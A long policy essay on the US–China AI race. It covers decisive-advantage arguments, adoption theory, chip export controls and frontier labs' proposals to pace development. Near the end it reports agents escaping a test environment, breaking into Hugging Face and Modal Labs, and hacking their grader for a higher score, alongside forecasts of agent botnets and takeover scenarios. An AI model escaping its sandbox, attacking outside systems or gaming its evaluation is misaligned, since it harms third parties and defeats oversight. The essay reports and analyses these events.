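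Meanwhile, only the states have laws written specifically to make frontier developers manage and disclose safety risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027.

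None of these laws limits how fast a company can develop AI, but they add legal penalties for breaking some of the voluntary promises the companies made at the White House. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, which is close to the accord's third step.

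## The claim that the first country to build advanced AI gains decisive power

Trump and his officials have not explained how an AI lead would let one country command another. Others have tried, starting from a 1965 paper about machines that design better machines. In the strongest version of their explanation, a lead of a few years, or perhaps only months, would let a country disarm any rival, even one with nuclear weapons.

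### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the idea its classic form, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

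Good believed human survival depended on building such a machine early, but he was not writing about rival countries.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, asked in his book *Superintelligence* how such an explosion would affect the balance of power. He called a strategic advantage decisive only if it was enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on the period, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

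Bostrom was mainly interested in whether a single project could get that far ahead of everyone else, and he thought this depended on how quickly machines went from human level to far beyond it. If the change took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish it before the second had started. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed the chapter in Katja Grace's online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest share of world output. He agreed that a very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a change.

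The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would need a much smaller boost from AI to gain decisive power than a start-up would. But its main rival, China, also has a very large economy, and it has nuclear weapons.

### The claim becomes a policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into an argument about American policy in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He predicted that superintelligence would become America's most important national defence project, and that poor security at American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a country can make up for falling behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, but not in superintelligence,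 because those who have it would "wield complete dominance over those who don't".

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reached a similar conclusion about policy. All 12 members voted for its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose top proposal was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress would fund AI, cloud and data centre companies through multiyear contracts. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before almost any others.

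The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, but then added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. AI that only matched humans might be like having a great many capable new employees. Surpassing the best humans at everything is close to superintelligence, which is a much stronger reason for an emergency programme.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), also argues in general terms that whichever country leads in key technologies, particularly those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. The chapter covers batteries and biotechnology as well as AI, so this argument does not explain why AI in particular would need a Manhattan Project.

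*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is six months behind. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. Even so, by August DeepCent is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute. American defence officials begin to wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

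"AI 2027" is intended as a prediction, not a recommendation. It has two endings, and in one of them the AI kills everyone, so neither country wins. It is set in 2027 because that seemed the single most likely year, although the median estimates behind it were somewhat later, and in July 2025 the median moved another year and a half later. The change affects when a lead might become decisive more than whether it would.

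The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also reconsiders whether one company would dominate. In this scenario, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it. A country's government can't use a lead that is divided among competing companies unless it gets them to work together. In the original story, the White House draws up plans to seize the other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent.

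### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is the most developed recent version of the argument. It describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armed forces.

In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its controls on chips and acted against smuggling and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. China does not match the abilities of America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set the rules. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

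Anthropic's case depends heavily on computing power. It cites one analysis in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Aschenbrenner had been far less confident in chip controls. He thought China could probably make enough adequate chips within a few years, build power stations faster than America, and steal the algorithms it lacked. If he was right about the chips, export controls will not secure a long lead. But both he and Anthropic think America could lose much of its lead by letting its technology leak.

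Anthropic is more cautious about what the leader would gain. It dislikes the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line, and it expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" instead. The company has a commercial interest in the measures it recommends, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

### How a small lead would widen

All the modern versions of the argument rely on recursive self-improvement to turn a small lead in AI into a large one. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the speed-up with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. In August 2027 of their story, the American multiplier is 25 and the Chinese one is 10. Each month, then, the Americans make 25 ordinary months of progress on algorithms and the Chinese make 10, so the gap grows by 15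 ordinary months. (Total progress speeds up less, because about half of it normally comes from adding compute, and the multiplier does not cover that.)

A lead can come to matter more even if it stays the same length. Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that capability, however measured, doubles every four months. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of coding tasks AI could handle had been doubling every four months since 2024. A country six months ahead is then one and a half doublings ahead, so its models are always 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable as its rival's.

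Now suppose that AI speeds up AI research, so that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first takes 4 months, the second 3.6, the third 3.24, and so on. Adding these up, the time in months needed for n doublings is

t = 40(1 − 0.9^n).

The rival follows exactly the same path six months later.

| Months since the start | Leader's doublings | Rival's doublings | Leader's advantage |
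|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 times |
| 24 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 8 times |
| 34 | 18.0 | 11.4 | 96 times |

The lead is six months in every row, but by month 34 it represents as much progress as 26 months would at the original pace. The gap would be even larger if the rival also improved more slowly because it had weaker models to help it.

The formula cannot hold for long, because it gives infinitely many doublings by month 40. Something would slow progress before then, such as a shortage of compute or the time needed to run experiments. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect diminishing returns too. In one of their examples, AI suddenly makes algorithmic research 100 times faster, and the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves perhaps five to ten times within weeks or months before levelling off. If the leader's progress levelled off first, the rival would start to catch up, so a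 huge advantage might last only a few months.

### How AI would become military power

A lead in AI strengthens an army only if it produces better weapons, more weapons, or a way to disable the other side's, so a model that is 96 times better on some test does not make an army 96 times stronger. These three results would take different amounts of time to achieve.

The first advantage from leading in AI would probably be in hacking, because hacking needs no factories. Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. But the model also helped defenders. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average in 2025.

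New weapons would take longer. Aschenbrenner compares the situation to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At a century of progress per decade, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years.

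In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei makes a more extreme comparison. He imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses", including 10 million working on military strategy and 10 million on making drones. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War. Those forces were some five centuries apart, so taken literally, the comparison requires military technology to advance more than ten times as fast as in Aschenbrenner's example, though Amodei may not have meant it so exactly.

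To dominate China, the leading country would also have to overcome China's nuclear weapons, which Aschenbrenner thinks it likely could. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He only sketches these systems and doesn't estimate what they would cost or how long they would take to build.

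Industrial superiority would take the longest to achieve. Aschenbrenner thinks robots could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, an economy grows almost fourteenfold in ten years, while at 3 percent it grows by about a third. The difference would eventually be overwhelming, but only if the rival went without similar robots for most of the decade. A six-month lead would be too short to outbuild China, though it might be long enough for a devastating cyberattack.

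### Acting before the rival catches up

If the rival will have the same technology in a year, the leader has a year to use its advantage. It could attack, or threaten to attack unless the rival gave up its own AI programme.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, compares this with the early nuclear age in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. When America had the bomb and expected the Soviet Union to get one, it could strike first or accept a long cold war. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking, but the American government did not strike. Alexander thinks superintelligence would create the same temptation, perhaps a stronger one, because the leading country might be able to change its rival's government without bloodshed.

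The trailing country can foresee this. AI 2027 concludes in its summary that a race to superintelligence ends in war, a deal or "effective surrender". In the story, the Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres while hawks in Beijing press for action against Taiwan, where most of America's AI chips are made. Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to strike first. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept limits on dangerous technology, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

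China would have to trust that promise after losing the means to enforce it.

How the leading country would behave is also uncertain. Grace's reading group disagreed about whether America's nuclear monopoly had been decisive. One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would have survived losing a few more cities. A third, drawing on Bostrom, said a government would probably not gamble on even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed. A country could therefore have a decisive advantage without using it or being sure it had one.

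### Who believes what

People who want America to lead in AI often sound as if they agree about what the leader would gain, but they don't.

Aschenbrenner makes the strongest claim. He expects a lead of a couple of years to bring complete dominance, and thinks a lead of months might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly. He also writes that a country months behind could never catch up. Kokotajlo and colleagues agree that the leading country will gain a decisive advantage by default, though they present this as a danger. For dominance to be permanent, the leader would have to use its advantage to stop everyone else from developing the same technology, since its rivals would otherwise develop it later.

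The commission's claim is weaker, because a country that tips the balance of power gains an edge that a rival can later remove, as the Soviet Union did when it tested its own bomb in 1949. Hegseth hopes for the same kind of edge from an "AI-first" military. Amodei's view falls between the commission's and Aschenbrenner's. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, but when he worries about power becoming permanent, he mostly means dictatorships using AI to control their own people.

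Anthropic's 2028 paper stresses that a large lead would help democracies negotiate favourable terms with authoritarian states, including on AI safety. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to others, making membership steadily more attractive until, ideally, every country joined. Both approaches require democracies to have something China wants and can't easily make for itself, but not the ability to disarm China.

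Others mainly want to keep a rival from gaining decisive power. After the Paris summit in February 2025, Anthropic called for democracies to lead so that authoritarian countries could not use AI "to establish global military dominance". Vance's fear of Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI is similar. This position relies partly on the strong claim, since there would be no need to stop a rival from gaining decisive power through AI if AI could not provide it. But America could achieve this goal without winning, either by keeping level with its rival or through a reliable agreement that neither country would build a system capable of giving it such power.

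The same person can make more than one of these claims. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), Amodei and Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote that the new administration could establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. That phrase could mean anything from a strong negotiating position to lasting dominance.

### Why some believers want to slow down

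Amodei is one of the doctrine's most prominent supporters, but in his essay with the swordsmen and the Marines, he proposes requiring tests of powerful models and letting the government block their release. Three months after writing it, he called for pacing.

The two positions are compatible, because someone who expects the first superintelligence to decide the future has a strong reason to make sure people can control it. Aschenbrenner, who thinks an international treaty on safety is unrealistic, wrote in 2024 that America should be ready to "cash in" part of its lead for safety. He imagined a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which a country could take without losing its lead if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead.

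In the doubling example, a three-month pause at any point before month 34 would reduce the leader's advantage in that month from 96 times to less than 7. At a constant pace, the same pause would reduce it only from 2.8 times to 1.7. Under either assumption, pausing early would leave the leader with no larger an advantage in month 34 than pausing late, so a government that had decided to give up three months of its lead could wait until the time would be most useful to safety researchers.

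## The case that adoption matters more than being first

A country whose models were 96 times better than its rival's would still have to put them to use. Some scholars think this is harder than building them, and that a country's power depends less on building the best AI first than on how widely its factories, offices and armed forces use it. Trump's officials hold a version of this view and use it to argue for selling American AI abroad, but it weakens their case against slowing AI development.

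### Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made the fullest historical case that adoption matters more than being first in a 2024 book about why industrial revolutions lift some countries above others. According to *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, from the university's Elliott School, he focuses less on which country made the great inventions than on which one spread them.

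Ding argues that the technologies that matter most to a country's rise are general-purpose ones, such as steam power, electricity and the computer. A general-purpose technology keeps improving and has uses in almost every industry, but it brings large gains only once people have invented other things to go with it. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit, some forty years after the first power stations opened. Ding rejects the usual explanation, which is that a country rises by dominating the new industries of its day, inventing products and exporting them at a large profit until others learn to copy them.

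The gains arrive late and in many industries at once, and by then the inventor's head start has usually gone. The country with the most people who can fit the technology to ordinary work benefits most. Ding calls the schools, training and professional standards that produce such people "skill infrastructure". For this work, a country needs many competent engineers more than it needs a few brilliant scientists.

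He tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and maintain machinery in many trades. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, while the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its industries and overtook Britain as the leading economy. The third is closest to the present dispute. In the 1980s Japanese companies took about half of the world semiconductor market, and many Americans expected Japan to become the top economic power. But American businesses used computers more widely, helped by rapid growth in computer science teaching, and Japan never caught up.

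Three cases is a small sample, and scholars knew how each had ended before anyone proposed the theory. The cases also concern economic growth over decades, so they are a poor guide to a weapon that works as soon as someone builds it.

Ding thinks AI is likely to be the next general-purpose technology, though he admits such forecasts are speculative. In *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), an interview on Good Authority's political science podcast, he argued that the contest with China depends less on innovation than on implementation. His book judged the United States better placed than China to spread the necessary skills, and he expects America to do well for that reason, not because it will build superintelligence first.

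### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar conclusion by looking at the technology itself. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" because they think people will have to adopt it step by step, as they did with earlier technologies. They do not consider it minor, and compare it to electricity.

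A follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), rejects the idea that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world. People who believe this often have in mind the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and changed world politics at once. The paper argues that AGI's arrival would be neither as obvious nor as immediately consequential. Some commentators already thought that OpenAI's o3, a model from spring 2025, qualified as AGI. Others disagreed, and governments had no reason to care who was right.

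They also expect any lead in models to be short. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, and most work for private companies, so no government can keep the methods secret for long. They wrote when American firms were ahead, but thought even an advantage of a few months would not be critical.

Their main argument is that a model's capability is different from power. An AI might be better than any medical researcher at designing experiments, but it cannot run large trials on patients unless people let it. Before a better model affects society, companies have to build products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to change, and each step has its own delays. They point out in a guide to the original essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. That changed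 when GPT-5 began to switch to them automatically. Laws and institutions can take far longer to change. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are well known.

Narayanan and Kapoor are least certain about recursive self-improvement. They doubt that AI could speed up its own development without limit, because experiments take money and compute, and some data can come only from the real world. They concede that they could be wrong, and they want an early-warning system. AI now does much more AI research than it did when they wrote. Most of their argument would still hold if AI progressed faster, since workers would still need retraining and hospitals would still need to change their rules. The argument is less convincing for hacking, because an intelligence agency could use a new model within days without anyone else having to adopt it.

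CNAS (2026) takes a position between these two authors and those who believe AI gives decisive power. Its researchers think AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China, for example through faster growth or influence over the world's information. But a government would have to apply AGI to particular tasks and do them more cheaply than by other means, which would sometimes be unworkable.

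### Winning by market share

Sacks made a related argument in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his statement. He wrote that people who feared AI had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he said, the best models had similar test scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He called this a "Goldilocks" situation but added that it could change.

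His evidence was sound for 2025, but it could only show that a take-off had not begun. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect leads to widen once AI takes over much of the research, so close competition before then also fits their forecast.

If no model will pull far ahead of the others, the remaining contest is to supply the world. Sacks told a conference in June 2025, according to MeriTalk, that America would have won if its technology made up, "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years. "The metric is market share," Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said that September, as quoted in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He meant market share for the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications. He suggested counting the tokens, or fragments of text, that each country's systems process, but those on Chinese systems are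 hard to count.

Ding uses "adoption" to mean the spread of a technology through a country's own economy, which is not quite the same as market share. If a Brazilian bank uses American chips and models to serve its customers better, Brazil becomes more productive, while the United States gets the revenue and perhaps some influence over Brazilian standards. Sacks and Krishnan are therefore closer to the theory that Ding rejects, in which countries become powerful by dominating a profitable new industry. Japan had a large share of the chip market in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States economically.

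Trump turned the idea into a programme through Executive Order 14320 in July 2025. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the programme aims to advance American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. Groups of companies assemble packages that cover every layer of the AI stack, from hardware to software applications. They had submitted 78 proposals by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

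In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", Trump's term. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The sellers get faster export reviews and priority when the government refers projects for federal financing.

The programme may add less to America's market share than the number of packages suggests. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the programme could become a way to approve deals companies would have made anyway. A second phase, due to open on 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without offering a full stack, which makes it easier to submit sales they had already planned.

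### Selling chips to China

China is the hardest case for a policy of winning by market share, because a chip sold there adds to both American sales and Chinese computing power.

The administration has changed its policy on selling AI chips to China several times. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to comply with Biden's export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell it there, which stopped sales. The administration reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In September Beijing told Chinese technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. On 8 December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw speed, if the American government received a 25 percent share. He continued to withhold Nvidia's newer Blackwell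 chips.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department set terms for exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Officials would consider applications case by case, and an independent laboratory in the United States would test the chips before export. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many as it sold to American customers, and had to show that those customers would still have enough supply.

Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips can often rent time on them in someone else's data centre, and by November the Commerce Department was trying to close this route. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a new rule restricts sales to such third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes, and requires licences for five more countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes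 the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, whom she calls Nvidia's former chief executive.

Supporters of selling chips to China want to keep it dependent on American technology. Krishnan argued that American sales take revenue away from Huawei and so slow its progress. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Developers write their software for the chips they have, and moving it to another company's chips is slow and expensive, so each year of sales should make it harder to switch. The sales also help pay for Nvidia's research, although the government's share of the revenue reduces that funding.

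Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued the opposite before a Senate subcommittee six days before Trump's H200 announcement. In his written testimony, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. China had plenty of engineers and was ahead in electricity, having added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. It was far behind only in compute. The best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers produced perhaps a hundred times as many.

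He did not believe China would stay dependent. He argued that Beijing's strategy is to buy foreign technology only until Chinese companies can replace it, and then to make other countries rely on China. He thought chip sales would repeat what happened with 5G mobile networks, where foreign suppliers filled the gaps in China's industry until it was strong enough to compete with them.

Beijing's instruction to stop buying Nvidia's chips partly supports both sides. It suggests that Chinese leaders see dependence on Nvidia as a weakness, as Krishnan would expect, but it also shows that they can limit that dependence whatever Washington is willing to sell.

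The point about Huawei's revenue looks weaker given how few chips Huawei can make. The analysis that Anthropic cited put Huawei's 2026 output at 4 percent of Nvidia's, and David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, puts it at roughly 1 to 2 percent of the output of American-designed chips. With so little supply, Huawei can probably sell everything it makes, whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Huawei's output will grow. In early 2025, Amodei told Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but too late to matter, because he expected the critical period to come by 2030.

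His answer assumes that very powerful AI is close. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that chip policy depends largely on whether that is true. If superintelligence is achievable, they would tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain. A Brookings commentary on their article suggests that Trump may be right to loosen controls if superintelligence is not imminent.

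Even someone who expects no superintelligence has a reason to refuse to sell chips to a rival, because adoption also takes a great deal of computing power. The H20 was weak at training models but good at running them, which is partly why Amodei wanted to ban it. If power comes from using AI throughout an economy, the H20 was a poor choice of chip to sell to a rival. Ding's theory offers a partial defence of the sale, because it treats skilled people, not hardware, as the main limit on adoption.

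The GAIN AI Act, backed by some members of Congress, would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. In January, the Commerce Department set a condition that American customers must not go short. This serves a similar purpose, but officials can change it without asking Congress.

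### What a few months' delay would cost

If adoption decides national power, a delay of a few months in new models does little to weaken a country. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds one percentage point a year to American economic growth, and that a three-month pause postpones all of it. The economy would then be about a quarter of a percent smaller than without the pause, a loss of a little under $80 billion a year in an economy of $31 trillion. Though large, that loss would hardly alter the balance of power. If the government then raised AI's contribution to 1.2 points a year, say by training more people to use it, the country would make up the loss in 15 months. The pause would probably cost less than this, because businesses could keep adopting existing models.

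Narayanan and Kapoor agree that how fast models improve matters less than most people think. They expect the harms of AI, like the benefits, to come when people deploy it, so they would concentrate on making deployment safe. Someone who accepts their whole argument has little reason to speed up AI development or slow it down.

Sacks accepts part of the argument but strongly opposes slowing down because, he says, rules get in the way of using AI as well as building it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) and cost roughly 40 percent less. Sacks called this "concerning" and blamed American bans on new data centres and the push for agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI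 regulation* (2026). He argued that America had won the internet through "permissionless innovation" and could win AI the same way.

He is right about data centres, since a company that cannot get computing power cannot use AI much, however good the models are. A developer can also lose customers for good during a long review before release, if they build their software around a competitor's model while they wait. But many businesses were turning to open-weight models like Kimi K3 to save money and keep control of their systems, and releasing a more powerful American model sooner would not have given them either.

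The reply is weaker against pacing than against regulation in general, because Congress could limit the training of much more capable models without restricting data centres or the sale of existing models.

Sacks also warned in June 2026 that America could lose its lead of six to nine months through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He defines winning as having 80 percent of the world's computing power, and by that measure losing the lead would be a commercial setback.

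## The AI companies' case for slowing within the American lead

The companies that hold most of the American lead in AI have been asking for more rules, which Sacks says threaten that lead. Their employees spoke up first, in July 2026, and by the end of November the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for limits on AI. Amodei, who has made the fullest case, wants America to use some of its lead to make AI safer without letting China get ahead.

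### The July incident and the employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. The agents were taking a hacking test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, to get a higher score, they broke into at least two outside companies: Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training.

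A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

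Most of these tools would be for verification. If two companies agree to limit how they use AI to develop AI, each needs a way to show the other that it is complying, ideally without giving away trade secrets. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussion, Leicht and Singer (2026) call such tools essential because the companies and governments involved trust one another so little. But they warn that the science is young and nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

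OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Amodei thought that point had come by September.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that, if left unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

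Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he argued that more capable agents, similarly misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also refused to treat the incident as one company's failure, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

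The incident is good evidence that large groups of agents can pursue a goal in ways their developer never wanted. The forecast is much less certain, and Amodei gave no calculation for it. It assumes that agents' hacking skills will improve faster than both their alignment and other people's defences. Defenders get better models too, as the makers of Firefox did, but a fix protects only the people who install it.

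Amodei opposed the pause that some researchers called for in 2023. The models of the time could do little that was dangerous, so he thought researchers could learn little about danger by studying them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study how those behaviours arise and test ways of preventing them. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for this work.

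### The three steps

Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singles out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

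Anthropic committed to this step immediately. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk replied, "Dario is right". Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in October.

Amodei modeled this on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks the comparison fails. He points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine anyone, but it can tell the public what it finds, if its agreement with the company allows that, and hope that customers or politicians care.

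The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". They would first have to decide what to limit. Leicht's candidates include the abilities of models, the use of computing power, and how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. He said that by mid-September the rest of the industry had offered little substantive response to Amodei's ideas.

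Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. In his November essay, Amodei described this more narrowly as coordinating with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

He does not think the steps must happen in order, but they depend on one another. An agreement among American companies needs evaluators to check it, and how long it can last depends on what China does.

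### Slowing by no more than the lead

Amodei added the condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead the projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because if they slowed any more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. He agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). In June, Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (reported in Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

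So Amodei accepts much of the administration's argument. He agrees that AI will strongly affect which countries are powerful, that China is the main rival, and that America is ahead. He disagrees with Trump about the risks of moving fast, which he thinks are large but which developers can reduce if they have time. He thinks America's lead gives it time to work on safety, whereas Trump cites the lead as a reason to do nothing.

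America can use that time only once, though, and the lead may be too short for Amodei's purpose. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong). The extra year or two he hoped for in September would use up that whole lead and probably more. The rest would have to come from China slowing too, or from a longer American lead.

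Amodei is also trying to lengthen the American lead. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he supports three bills in Congress, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, as ways of restraining China. His strategy therefore combines pacing, which slows American companies, with export controls, which slow Chinese ones.

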